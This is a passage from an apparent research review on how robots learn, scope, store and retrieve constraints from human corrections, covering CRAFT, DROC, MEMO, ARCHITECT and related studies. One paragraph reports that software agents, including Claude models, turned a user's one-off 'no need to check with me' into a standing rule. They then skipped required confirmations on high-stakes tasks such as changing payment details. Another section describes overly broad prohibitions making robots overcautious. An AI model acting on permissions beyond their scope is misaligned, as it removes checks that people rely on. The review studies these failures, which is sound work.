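To find the weights, the robot tracks every combination that could still be right. It picks one near the middle of the remaining range and starts to move. If the person pushes the arm left, the robot assumes that moving left would improve the path under the true limit and discards every combination for which that is false. It ignores how hard the person pushed. In a simulated comparison, this method needed about 12 corrections, while one that also used the size of each correction needed about 240.

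Because the robot always picks a combination near the middle, each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining range, where r is the number of unknown weights. This limits how many corrections the person has to give. Suppose there are two weights, each between −4 and 4, so the possible combinations fill a square with an area of 64. If any combination within 0.1 of the right one is good enough, the target is a circle with an area of about 0.031. Each correction removes at least half of what remains, and halving 64 eleven times brings it below the target area, so the robot needs at most 11 corrections. With ten weights and the same ranges, the limit rises to about 400.

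The method can also detect when no combination in the starting range fits. The set of remaining combinations then shrinks toward the edge of the range, and the robot reports a failure instead of adopting a bad limit. This happened after seven corrections in a simulated test where the researchers had deliberately made the range too small. They did not test what happens when the robot lacks a feature it needs, which is the more likely problem in a home.

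Fifteen people tried the method. In two computer games, they used keys to steer a drone through a gate and a robot arm through a slot. They taught the robot a working limit in 89% of attempts, with about 16 corrections. On a real arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving, they made corrections by pushing the arm and succeeded in 84% of attempts, with about seven corrections. The main cause of failure was people correcting in the wrong direction. The method never restores a combination it has discarded, so a wrong correction can permanently rule out the right limit.

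The robot also learned only the parts of the limit that it came close to. In the drone game, all the targets were above the gate, so the drone learned where the top edge was but not the bottom one. Similarly, an arm that always approached the laptop from the left might learn only its left edge, even though the word "laptop" covers every side.

### Could words offer the same assurance?

None of the language systems described here can determine how many corrections a person will need to give, or prove that no limit they can express fits what the person wants. The nearest substitute is in the system by Feng and colleagues, which requests clarification when its language model classifies a sentence as unclear, but the model may be wrong with high confidence. The filter by Tabbara and colleagues could not request clarification. When the instruction was to grasp a cube of a certain color and the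 scene held only a cylinder of that color, the filter guided the arm correctly in 64% of runs but never reported the mismatch.

Xie and colleagues could prove their bound because each push rules out a definite set of weights. No comparable formula exists for "not over the laptop," which can change the object, the features and the size of the forbidden area at once. Simple follow-up remarks are more promising. The keys in the computer games stood for directions such as up and down, which a person could say instead. The robot could use the first sentence to choose the object and the features, then treat "higher" or "farther left" as it would a push. If the remaining weights shrank toward the edge of their range, the robot could tell the person that it has no limit that fits.

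None of these studies tested such a combination. It would have to tolerate mistakes better than the method for pushes does, because a speech recognition error, such as "right" for "left", could permanently rule out the limit the person wanted.

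## How far should one correction reach?

A safety filter can keep the cup away from one laptop today, but tomorrow the laptop may be at the other end of the table, or the robot may be carrying soup. The robot must then decide whether the correction still applies. A correction's reach is the set of later situations to which it should apply. FLEX uses a language model to estimate the reach from the person's likely purpose. Zhang and colleagues built CRAFT to infer it from the feedback a robot receives over many tasks at the same site.

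### Two rules that fit the same remark

If a robot sets a glass beside a laptop near the table's edge and a person says "Not there," they could mean to keep drinks away from the laptop or away from the edge. CRAFT gives each possible rule a probability and updates it with Bayes' theorem. It multiplies a rule's probability by 0.95 if the rule predicted the person's reaction and by 0.05 if it didn't, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The 0.05 allows for errors, such as a camera misjudging where the laptop is.

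Suppose these are the only two rules and each starts at 50%. Both predict the objection, so the remark favors neither:

P(laptop rule) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.50

The next day, the laptop is in the middle of the table. The robot puts the glass in its old spot near the edge, and the person accepts it. The laptop rule predicted this, but the edge rule predicted another objection:

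P(laptop rule) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

A second acceptance in the same spot would raise the probability to 99.7%. If the person had objected on the second day, the probability of the edge rule would have risen to 95% instead.

The robot learns which rule is right only by putting the glass in the disputed spot. If it had put the glass well away from both the laptop and the edge, both rules would have predicted acceptance, and each would have stayed at 50% no matter how many glasses the robot delivered that way.

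CRAFT reduces every reaction to a yes or no and does not use the speaker's words, although "not near the laptop" would have settled the matter at once. Someone who says "not over the laptop" tells the robot more than a yes or no would, but does not say whether the rule also covers phones or soup.

### Memory, rules and a fallback

A robot using CRAFT works through a series of jobs. In each one, it looks at the scene and either holds off or picks an action from a short menu, such as which object to move or where to put it. It gets a verdict only on actions it completes, so dropping a glass doesn't teach it a false rule about where glasses belong.

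To decide what is acceptable, Zhang and colleagues use a method they call the scope ladder. It combines three predictors, each of which estimates the probability that the person will accept an action:

- Memory finds the three most similar scenes in which the robot has a verdict on the same action, and lets them vote. Closer matches count for more.
- The rule predictor tracks the probabilities of about 1,800 explicit rules and adds up those of the rules that would allow the action. Some rules concern an object's color or kind, others its position, and others whether anything stands within 6, 8 or 10 centimeters of the target.
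- The open learner fits a simple statistical formula to the objects, colors and positions the robot perceives. It is there for requirements that none of the rules can express.

A robot that relies on memory applies a correction only in scenes that resemble the original, while a rule lets it apply the same correction to a table that looks completely different.

The ladder weights the predictors by how well they have predicted past verdicts. The rules start with a weight of 0.6, and the open learner and memory start with 0.2 each. After every verdict, the system multiplies each weight by the probability that predictor had assigned to the verdict. If the rules had assigned 90%, the open learner 75% and memory 50%, the weights become 0.54, 0.15 and 0.10, or 68%, 19% and 13% after rescaling.

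These weights pool results from every kind of scene, so if the rules have done well in new scenes, they can outweigh memory even in a scene the robot has met before. For example, if the camera overestimates the distance between the laptop and the glass by 5 centimeters, the rules may allow a spot that the person rejected yesterday with the table laid out in exactly the same way. The ladder therefore uses memory alone whenever memory contains a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene.

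The robot takes the action with the highest probability if that probability is at least 50%, and otherwise does nothing. When the researchers allow questions, the robot asks a question when that probability is between 25% and 75%. The answer gives a verdict on every action on the menu, but no reasons.

### Tests at 150 simulated sites

The main study used 150 new sites, each a set of rendered tabletop scenes with its own hidden rule. A program generated the rules and supplied the verdicts. Each site had 40 jobs. In the first four, the robot received verdicts on every possible action, so it always had more information than a single correction such as "Not there." Only the other 36 jobs counted toward its score.

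The robot earned a point for an acceptable action, lost a point for an unacceptable one, lost half a point for asking a question and scored zero for holding off. Zhang and colleagues set their analysis and four conditions for success before producing any results, and the ladder met all four.

Without questions, the ladder averaged 0.564 points per job in new scenes, against 0.490 for memory alone, a gain of 0.074 per job, or 2.7 points over 36 jobs. When about 62% of jobs repeated an earlier scene, the gain was 0.052 per job, or 1.9 points over 36 jobs. These gains are modest, but the gains in new scenes were similar on two other sets of 150 sites, at 0.081 and 0.060 per job.

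When questions were allowed, the ladder resulted in 14% fewer wrong actions than memory in new scenes and 27% fewer in repeated ones, with about 40% fewer questions. In repeated scenes, both methods resulted in the same number of acceptable actions, so the ladder's advantage there was fewer mistakes and fewer questions.

Another of the three studies compared parts of the ladder, without questions. The table gives average points per job.

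| Method | New scenes | Repeated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.492 | 0.653 |
| Rules and open learner | 0.551 | 0.621 |
| All three, weighted | 0.565 | 0.656 |
| Full ladder, with memory deciding in near-identical scenes | 0.573 | 0.699 |
| Rules and open learner, with perfect perception | 0.682 | 0.732 |
| Hidden rule known | 0.861 | 0.862 |

In new scenes, most of the gain over memory came from the rules. In repeated scenes, the rules did worse than memory, and the weighted combination only matched it. The ladder outperformed memory in these scenes only once memory had priority.

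The rule predictor managed this even though the researchers had removed the hidden rule's whole family from its list. It could still find a rule that gave mostly the same answers. In a harder test, the hidden rule had a form that the list could not express, and the ladder's lead over memory in new scenes shrank to 0.022.

### What faulty perception costs

With perfect information about the scene, the rules and open learner gained 0.131 points per job in new scenes and 0.112 in repeated ones. The gain in new scenes is larger than the ladder's lead over memory there.

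The robot correctly detected whether an object was present about 97% of the time and usually got the color right, but its typical position error was about 4 centimeters. That is large when a rule depends on whether something is within 6, 8 or 10 centimeters of the target. If the glass is 8 centimeters from the laptop, the robot may perceive a gap of 4 or 12. It then attributes the person's judgment to the wrong rule, and may also misapply the right one.

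Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of making the learner more tolerant of such errors. The best recovered 0.011 of the 0.131 points lost. They conclude that better vision would probably help more. Even with perfect vision, the rules and open learner stayed 0.179 points below a robot given the hidden rule, because they received verdicts only on their own actions and the right family of rules was missing.

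### Comparisons with language-model agents

In those studies, the robot chose actions but did not carry them out. Zhang and colleagues also ran smaller tests in which a simulated robot pushed blocks and cups across a table, using images from its camera. Each method did 120 scored jobs over six series.

The first comparison system was an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. It received past examples and a record of its own actions, and kept notes on the rules that seemed to apply. The researchers also adapted two published robot systems to the same test. DROC stores lessons from spoken corrections, and CarryOn keeps editable memories of users and scenes. Both adaptations used the same language model.

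| Method | Acceptable jobs, of 120 | Wrong actions attempted | Optional questions | Acceptable jobs after a rule change, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder, first test | 96 | 13 | 6 | 21 |
| Language-model agent | 94 | 9 | 11 | 23 |
| DROC adaptation | 93 | 13 | 12 | 19 |
| Ladder, second test | 96 | 12 | 7 | 17 |
| CarryOn adaptation | 90 | 9 | 17 | 22 |

The ladder completed slightly more jobs than each method it was compared with and asked fewer questions, but it attempted more wrong actions than the agent and the CarryOn adaptation. Part of its lead came from speed. Each method that used a language model had 60 seconds per decision. The agent exceeded that limit on seven jobs and the CarryOn adaptation on nine, while the ladder decided almost instantly.

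With only six series per method, differences of two or three jobs mean little. The DROC comparison is even weaker because the researchers ran that adaptation later, on series they had already used, and compared its results with the earlier ones. DROC and CarryOn are also designed to learn from what people say, but the adaptations received only verdicts, so the scores don't indicate how either system would handle a correction like "not over the laptop."

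### When the rule changes without warning

In half of the series, the hidden rule changed partway through and nobody told the robot. The ladder did better than the CarryOn adaptation in series with a fixed rule, completing 56 of 60 jobs acceptably against 49. After a change it did worse, completing 17 of 30 against 22 and attempting nine wrong actions against five. The language-model agent also did better than the ladder after changes, with four wrong attempts. These scores may overstate how well all the methods did, because the old and new rules sometimes allowed the same action.

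An earlier demonstration shows how the ladder can get stuck. A simulated arm had to put a bowl on a white plate for six jobs and then, without notice, on a blue one. It kept choosing the white plate, and three rejections lowered its confidence only to about 84%. It never asked a question because its confidence had to fall below 75% first.

Old memories can cause the same trouble when a scene repeats. Zhang and colleagues tried deleting earlier approvals of an action once the person rejected it in what looked like the same scene. This helped, but closed only about 5% of the gap between their robot and one that knew the new rule.

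### Too narrow or too broad

Many tests can detect when a robot applies a correction too narrowly and repeats its mistake, but not when it applies the correction too broadly and refuses acceptable actions. *OopsieRecover* (2026) reports that a robot learned to "avoid colliding with the steam handle" from one correction and then prevented the collision in 10 of 10 new scenes. An operator steered the robot toward the handle in every trial, so the correction always applied, and a robot that refused to go anywhere near the handle might have scored just as well.

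*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) reports both benefits and harm, although its corrections are learned adjustments to a robot's movements, not sentences. In 900 comparisons across 18 tasks, applying the adjustments rescued 34% of attempts and spoiled 9%. At half strength, they rescued 39% and spoiled 5%. Most of that improvement came in scenes the corrections had not covered. On some tasks they had covered, half strength was much worse, and success on one fell from 84% to 52%. It may make sense to apply such an adjustment fully where someone taught it and at reduced strength elsewhere, but a hard limit can't be partly applied.

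Language models can generalize too narrowly or too broadly. When Zhang and colleagues had a small language model write rules from scenes and verdicts, most of its rules were too narrow. Models that learn from what people say tend to generalize too broadly. *RLVF* (2024) found that when existing training methods got a language model to follow verbal feedback, the model also followed it in answers where it did not apply. The paper's own method greatly reduced this.

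Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found a similar pattern in software agents that run on current models and write notes to themselves. During a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated file, a simulated user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. Of the 599 notes the agents wrote afterward, 93% were broader than the instruction. "Go ahead, no need to check with me" became a standing rule never to ask. In later simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing payment details, two Claude models with these notes acted without the necessary check in 35% to 81% of attempts, depending on the model and task. Without any memory, they did so less than 1% of the time.

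Better notes would not fully solve this. When the same models received the original conversation instead, they still applied the user's words too broadly and skipped the check in 10% to 60% of attempts. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of memory in personal assistants, also found that written notes helped agents keep up with changing preferences but did not keep them from applying those preferences in the wrong situations.

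The remark in the experiment by Liang and colleagues was a permission. Applying a permission too broadly can make a robot dangerous, whereas applying a prohibition too broadly makes it overcautious. For example, if someone says "it's fine, go over the laptop" because the laptop is shut, a robot that remembers the permission but not the reason will carry coffee over open laptops.

### Why overly broad prohibitions last

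If a robot learns too narrow a rule from a correction and repeats the mistake, the person will probably object again, and the robot can widen the rule. People are less likely to notice a rule that is too broad. For example, a robot that wrongly concludes that glasses must stay away from the table's edge will put them in the middle, where nobody minds. Because it never uses the edge, nobody tells it that the edge is fine.

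Learning theorists call this apple tasting. A learner sorts apples and finds out whether one is rotten only by tasting it. If it throws a good apple away, it never learns of the mistake. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Apple Tasting* that this missing feedback can greatly increase the number of mistakes. Suppose a robot may put a glass anywhere except in one unknown place. It can try each place as it comes up, and a single objection identifies the forbidden one. Now suppose only one unknown place is allowed. If someone told the robot the right answer after every decision, it would again need just one mistake. If it gets feedback only when it acts, the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions can bring ten times as many mistakes. A broad prohibition with one exception, such as "no drinks on this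 table except on the coaster," is therefore much harder to learn than a single forbidden spot when the robot gets feedback only on its actions.

The bias remains even if the learner only becomes more reluctant instead of stopping. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option is worth zero on average, with random variation. The learner tries it twice, then tries it ten more times if the results are good but only once more if they are bad. A learner with bad early results therefore has little chance to offset them, and about 59% of learners end up underrating the option. Psychologists call this bias the hot stove effect.

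People may notice some overly broad rules without any test. They will soon complain if a robot refuses to deliver coffee, but they may not if it always takes a needlessly long route, because the coffee still arrives.

### When a mistake can do damage

CRAFT's scoring penalizes a wrong action as much as it rewards an acceptable one. That may be fair for choosing a plate, but the harm from spilling water into a laptop far outweighs the benefit of placing a glass well.

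The main study included a more cautious memory that held off whenever it had no matching case. In new scenes without questions, it completed 16.9 acceptable actions per 36 jobs and about 2.2 wrong ones, compared with 24.7 and about 4.5 for the ladder. If an acceptable action earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the ladder is clearly better. If a wrong action loses more than about 3.5 points, the cautious memory is better. At ten points, both score below zero, which is worse than a robot that never acts.

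A learner that took the higher penalty for harm into account would act less often, so these figures exaggerate the problem. Zhang and colleagues ran a study in which the penalty for harm was ten times as large, and no learner beat a robot that never acted in new scenes. But the study failed its own validity check, so they do not count it as evidence. They make no safety claim for CRAFT. All of its results come from simulation, with generated requirements and feedback.

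*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning system that lets the user choose how often it may miss a danger. A person watches a robot, in this case a small drone, and stops it whenever it becomes unsafe. The system records the drone's state at each stop and measures the distance from each recorded state to the nearest other recorded state. It uses these distances to set a radius, and gives a warning whenever the drone comes within that radius of a recorded state. With 25 recorded states and an allowed miss rate of 20%, the radius is the 21st smallest of the 25 distances. On average, the system will miss at most 20% of the states in which the person would have stopped the drone.

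A lower miss rate requires a larger radius, which usually means more false alarms. In the laptop example, the robot would keep the cup out of more places that were acceptable. Feldman and colleagues reduced false alarms by also using examples of safe flight. Their guarantee assumes that the drone keeps flying under the same conditions, so it would not hold in a new kitchen. The lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in N + 1, where N is the number of recorded states, so with four corrections it would be 20%. One correction would not be enough to set a radius, because there would be no second state to measure the distance to.

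Another approach is to put a price on each error and derive from the prices when the robot should ask. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, does this for robots that receive written instructions. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, refusing a clear one costs 4, and asking costs 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. These costs express priorities, and an operator can change them. If p is the probability that putting the glass in the old spot is acceptable, the expected costs are:

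- put it there: 20 × (1 − p)
- ask first: p + 2 × (1 − p)
- refuse: 4 × p

The robot should act only if p is above 18/19, or about 94.7%. It should refuse if p is below 40% and otherwise ask.

On the second day at the table, the laptop rule and the edge rule each have a probability of 50%. Putting the glass in the old spot then has an expected penalty of 10, compared with 2 for refusing and 1.5 for asking, so the robot should ask. CRAFT would also ask at 50%, if it had a question left. If the person says yes, the laptop rule rises to 95%, just above the threshold for using the spot without asking next time. If the penalty for damage were 100 instead of 20, that threshold would be about 99%, and the robot would need a second yes. With the original penalties, the arm that kept choosing the white plate would have asked at 84%.

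In tests, Derner's system carried out none of the 142 unsafe written instructions. But its thresholds are useful only if its probabilities are accurate, and Derner fitted the probabilities to 432 labeled household instructions. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the ladder's probabilities are accurate, so an estimate of 95% might be wrong more than 5% of the time.

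## How are corrections stored and brought back in later tasks?

Even a rule with the right scope doesn't help if the robot can't find it the next time it carries coffee. Many recent robots use a language model to plan their steps or write their control code, and the model has no record of earlier tasks except what is in its prompt. Last week's correction can affect today's delivery only if the system saved it and puts it back into the prompt. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, an early system that does both.

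### One constraint from sentence to reuse

In their main example, someone asks a robot arm to put scissors in the top drawer. The arm reaches for the scissors while the drawer is still shut, and the person says, "You should open the drawer first." DROC handles this in five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4, sorts the correction into one of two levels. Plan-level corrections concern which steps to take and include constraints and preferences. Skill-level corrections concern how to carry out a step, such as where to grip. This one is plan-level.
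2. The model receives the correction, the current step and the original plan, and writes a new plan that opens the drawer first.
3. Once the plan is right, the model goes back over the exchange and extracts whatever might help in similar tasks. Here, that is the reason for the correction: the robot has only one arm, so it can't open a drawer while holding scissors.
4. DROC saves this constraint under the name of the task.
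5. When a new task arrives, the model picks out the saved tasks that are related to it in meaning. Limits of the robot itself and the user's preferences are always available, whatever the task. The one-arm constraint joins a numbered list in the planner's prompt, so the next plan should open the container before the arm picks anything up.

When a robot arm using DROC misses the drawer handle, the person gives two skill-level corrections, "Move a little bit to the right" and "a bit more." To interpret the second, the model must look up the previous movement. Afterward, DROC saves the grip position and how far to pull.

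To find the right lesson for a skill, DROC compares an image of the new object with images from the related tasks and uses the closest match. The task's name isn't enough, because "open the drawer" may refer to a drawer with a knob or one with a horizontal handle, and a grip that works on the knob fails on the handle.

"Not over the laptop" doesn't fit clearly into either level. It expresses a preference, so DROC would probably send it to the planner. But carrying the cup is a single step in the plan, and the code for that step determines the route, so the planner could receive the rule and still produce the same plan. Even if the rule reached the right prompt, it would be text that the language model might fail to follow, whereas a safety filter would enforce it.

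### Corrections per task

Zha and colleagues tested DROC on a real robot arm, and three of the authors gave the corrections. They repeated five short tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting tape in it, and changed the objects or their positions between rounds. In the first round, DROC needed fewer than half as many corrections as Code as Policies, an earlier system that treats each correction as a new instruction and saves nothing. After two rounds, DROC needed few or no corrections.

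Those were mostly corrections about skill. Seven pairs of longer tasks were closer to the laptop problem, with the robot able to use what it learned in the first task of each pair in the second. For example, while bringing a cup, it learned that the user doesn't drink black coffee, and in the next task it had to make coffee. The comparison system reused saved plans without extracting any general knowledge. The table shows the average number of corrections in the second task.

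| What the robot had to remember | DROC | Reusing saved plans |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| What the robot or task allows | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| Facts about the scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

DROC did better in every row, but the researchers ran each pair only three times. When the task depended on a preference, they still had to correct the robot about once every two tasks. They also knew how the system worked, so other people might have had to correct the robot more often.

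### What the robot saves

MEMO, the system presented in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026), rewrites each correction before saving it. If someone tells it "you hit the table while you were moving," it may save "ensure the robot stays a safe height above the table." MEMO files most corrections under an action and the objects involved, such as "open" and "toaster." It files general rules, like the one about height, under a shared key so the robot can find them in any task. It also saves code that worked, after replacing specific numbers with variables.

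While the robot is idle, a language model condenses related entries, so fifty remarks about opening doors might become a few. It also drops remarks that conflict with code that has worked before.

Rewriting makes a correction useful in more situations, but it can remove the conditions that made it correct. In one of the paper's examples, an instruction to grab a handle at exact coordinates becomes "move to the door handle," which is sensible because the next handle will be somewhere else. But similar rewriting could turn "stay 30 centimeters from the laptop while it's open" into "avoid the laptop," which omits the distance and the condition. The rule about the table doesn't specify a height either, and it makes no exception for wiping the table, which requires touching it.

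Dropping remarks that conflict with working code is riskier for constraints than for skills. Suppose the arm has often carried coffee straight across the table, and then someone puts a laptop there and says "not over the laptop." The correction conflicts with code that has worked many times, so MEMO might discard it. Christie and colleagues reason that good advice should agree with successful code. That makes sense for opening a door, but people often state a constraint because the robot completed the task in a way they didn't like.

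ARCHITECT, the system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), saves more detail. A language model writes the robot's program and turns each correction into a reusable skill. In one case, a person told the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf, and not to let go if the box would fall. The resulting skill applies to any held object and any surface of uncertain height. Its code lowers the object by up to 25 centimeters, stops when it meets a force of 5 newtons, and only then opens the gripper. The person hadn't given either number. The skill also includes notes on when to use it and what can go wrong, so someone can read it and notice if the language model has misunderstood the correction.

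A correction saved as code can preserve details that a short paraphrase would lose, but it affects the robot only when a program uses that code. If the robot saved "go around the laptop" as part of its routine for carrying cups, a new program for carrying soup might not include that instruction.

### Finding the right rule

To decide which corrections to put in the prompt, MEMO compares the robot's next step with the action and objects attached to each saved entry:

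match = (λ₁ × similarity of actions + λ₂ × similarity of objects) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each similarity counts. Suppose both are 0.5, and MEMO has stored "not over the laptop" under "carry" and "cup." If the robot is about to carry a bowl of soup, the action similarity is 1.0 and the object similarity might be 0.5, for a total of 0.75. If it is about to wash the cup, the action similarity might be 0.2 and the object similarity 1.0, for a total of 0.6. MEMO is therefore more likely to retrieve the rule for the soup, as it should.

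But the score covers only the objects the robot plans to handle, and the laptop isn't one of them. The soup scores 0.75 whether or not there is a laptop on the table. To avoid this problem, MEMO would have to store the correction as a general rule.

Retrieving too much can also make a robot perform worse. In simulation, MEMO poured from a can successfully in every attempt. Without the condensing step, it succeeded in only 40% of attempts, because it retrieved remarks unrelated to pouring, which made its code worse.

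ARCHITECT loads every saved skill before writing a program instead of searching for relevant ones, so it can't leave out one that matters. But the prompt grows with each correction, and Christie and colleagues cite research showing that language models perform worse as their input gets longer. Chen and colleagues' user study involved only two tasks, so it didn't test what happens after a year of corrections.

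Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, argue that a robot should retrieve rules based on whether they apply to the task, not how closely they resemble it. A rule about keeping liquids away from laptops resembles any task near a laptop, but it applies only if the robot is moving a liquid. Their system keeps a list of written safety rules and, before planning, selects the ones that apply.

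To do this, a vision-language model describes the scene in words, and the system combines the description with the task. One small neural network represents each rule as a point, x. Another uses the task and scene to set the position of a dividing plane, given by w and b. The system then calculates which side of the plane each rule is on:

d = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖

If d is positive, the rule applies. The points stay fixed while the plane changes with the task, so the laptop rule can apply when the robot carries coffee but not when it carries a dry sponge.

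The researchers tested this on 150 new combinations of task and scene, with 93 rules to choose from. People had marked which rules applied to each combination. For comparison, an ordinary similarity search selected the same number of rules.

| Measure | Learned selection | Similarity search |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable rules that it selected | 37.5% | 24.3% |
| Selected rules that applied | 40.2% | 26.1% |
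| Exactly the right set | 2.7% | 0% |

Learned selection was clearly better, but it still missed more than 60% of the applicable rules, and most of the rules it chose didn't apply. A robot with this memory could have stored a rule about liquids and laptops and still plan a coffee delivery without retrieving it.

### Checking the plan and adding rules

Wu and colleagues therefore have a second model, the Safety Inspector, check each plan before the robot acts. If the plan looks unsafe, the Inspector writes a corrected list of all the rules that apply, and the planner tries again. After three failures, the robot calls for human help. Another model reviews the Inspector's corrections. The system uses the approved ones to retrain the rule selector and the Inspector, and adds any new rules to the permanent list. It never deletes rules, so the list can only grow, much like Santos and colleagues'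 failure set.

In a test of 390 cases from new scenes, the best Inspector judged 97.7% of plans correctly. When it correctly rejected a plan, its full correction was exactly right 67.1% of the time.

This feedback comes entirely from models, so it can't supply personal preferences. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that human feedback also matters for skills. On eight tasks with a real arm, ARCHITECT succeeded in an average of 81% of attempts after corrections from a human expert, and 38% after corrections from a vision-language model. Sometimes the gripper released an object too high because the robot had misjudged the depth. A person could see this at once, but it was hard to detect from camera images.

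Wu and colleagues also tested whether their system improved with experience. It worked through 50 scenes in five groups of ten, learning from each group before starting the next. People judged the final plans both safe and complete in 30% of scenes in the first group, then 40%, 20%, 20% and 50% in the later groups. With ten scenes per group, a single scene changes the result by ten percentage points. The researchers attribute the uneven progress to some groups being harder than others.

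Selecting more of the applicable rules did not reliably lead to better plans. The system selected 46% and 44% of them in the third and fourth groups, where its plans were worst, but only 23% in the last group, where its plans were best.

### Carrying lessons over to new tasks

To build MEMO's memory, 20 people watched a simulated arm attempt 20 tasks and gave 224 pieces of feedback over about 12 hours. They went through the tasks three times. The first pass took 13 people, the second four and the third three, which suggests that the robot needed less help each time.

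Christie and colleagues then tested the robot on five new tasks without giving any more feedback. It succeeded in about 30% of attempts with an empty memory and 78% with the full one. Without the condensing step, it succeeded in 42%. An adaptation of DROC that received the same feedback succeeded in at most 40%.

The researchers next used the memory from simulation on a real arm, where people could give up to five more corrections per attempt. MEMO succeeded in 88% of attempts with an average of 1.5 corrections, and the DROC adaptation succeeded in 60% with an average of 2.8. The exact percentages are uncertain because each task had only five attempts, but the lessons from simulation clearly helped the real robot.

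Chen and colleagues asked six people to teach ARCHITECT to place a cup upright on a table and then a pasta box upright on a shelf. Across six conditions, they varied whether people could correct the robot and whether it had a library of saved skills. With an empty library, the robot needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial. With the skills each person had taught it in an earlier task, it needed 0.83, and three of the six people didn't have to correct it. When nobody could correct the robot on the second task, it failed for all six people if it had no library and succeeded for four if it had one.

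The robot failed the second task for two of the three people who had given only one correction on the first task, and succeeded for all three who had given more. Chen and colleagues point out that the robot sometimes gripped an object well by luck, so nobody corrected it and it saved no lesson about gripping. The same problem applies to constraints. If the arm happens to miss a laptop all week, nobody objects, and the robot has no rule to follow when someone puts the laptop in its path.

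### When a lesson should expire

A robot has to remember corrections from one day to the next so that people don't have to repeat them, but if it never erases anything, it will act on facts that are no longer true. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 400 works, sorts what a robot remembers by when the robot should check that the information is still true. These categories apply to the coffee arm as follows.

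| What the robot remembers | Example | When to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| What the task requires | Don't carry coffee over the laptop | After a new task or correction |
| What corresponds to what | This dark rectangle is the laptop | When the objects or the stage of the task change |
| How things respond to movement | This cup spills if the arm turns quickly | When the tool, material or contact changes |
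| What has already happened | The coffee is on the table | After a new action or observation, or when the scene resets |

A new cup is therefore a reason to check the safe turning speed again, but not to forget about the laptop.

Two of DROC's lessons, that a white shelf was full and that the robot had only one arm, show why these distinctions matter. The shelf may have room again once someone takes a book. DROC tracks objects by updating its notes after its own actions and people's corrections, so it might not notice that somebody else had made space.

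A robot can also revise its memory when it sees that something has changed. In a test reported in *CarryOn* (2026), researchers moved objects but left their old locations in the system's memory. The system replaced the old location with the new one in 76 of 88 trials with text requests and 77 of 88 with image requests, but it couldn't check a preference by looking.

According to the review, a summary may also leave out a detail that becomes important later. If the person said "not over the laptop while I'm on this call" and the robot saved only "not over the laptop," it can't tell later that the rule was temporary. Saving the original sentence and the situation alongside the rule would take little space and let the robot reconsider what the person meant.

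### Fewer corrections or fewer violations

The number of corrections per task is easy to count, but a drop can mean either that the robot has become more skillful or that it is respecting more of the person's constraints. Suppose the first delivery needs four corrections, three about gripping the cup and one about the laptop, and the next delivery needs only one. Corrections have fallen by 75%, but if the remaining one is about the laptop, the robot has learned to hold the cup without learning the constraint. The number can also fall because the laptop isn't there or because the person has stopped watching.

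*Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences* (Zhao, Du and An, 2026) measured safety the most directly of the studies, though it didn't use spoken corrections. It gave a mobile robot a memory of unsafe commands, where each entry records the command, the scene, the harm and the time. The system also combines similar cases into general rules, such as blocking commands to push fragile objects, and gives each rule a confidence score. Over 200 interactions, it condensed 78 cases into 12 rules. When the planner proposed pushing a glass vase, the system found a similar case and blocked the command, and the planner chose a route around the vase.

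The researchers tested the memory in 50 scenarios.

| Method | Safe | Task completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 52% | 98% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 78% | 89% | 11% |
| Memory of violations | 94% | 97% | 3% |

Zhao and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their system blocks a command before the robot acts, so the planner can't ignore a rule once the system has found it. But the memory started with ten recorded violations. Such a record describes harm that a person prevents by objecting in time, so another program would have to turn an objection like "not over the laptop" into an entry before the memory could use it.

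The next table compares what the five systems save, how they use it later and what their main tests measured.

| System | What it saves | How it finds a lesson | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROC | Constraints, preferences and skill settings | Meaning of the task and appearance of objects | Corrections per task |
| MEMO | Rewritten corrections and working code | Similar actions and objects, or a shared key | Task success and number of corrections |
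| ARCHITECT | Written rules and code | Loads everything | Task success and number of corrections |
| Constraint Space (Wu and colleagues) | Written safety rules | A learned test of whether each rule applies | Rules selected, and plans that people judged safe and complete |
| Safety memory (Zhao and colleagues) | Past violations and rules drawn from them | Similar commands and scenes | Safety, task success and false alarms |

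DROC's longer tasks come closest to testing whether a robot respects a spoken constraint later, since a person should have to correct the robot again if it breaks one. But Zha and colleagues didn't report violations separately. Zhang and colleagues counted wrong actions when they compared CRAFT with an adaptation of DROC. However, they ran the comparison only in simulation, and the feedback consisted of verdicts instead of sentences.

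The review by Huang and colleagues proposes a more direct test. Researchers would run the same robot with and without what it had learned from earlier attempts, keeping everything else the same, and calculate

gain = success rate with the memory − success rate without it

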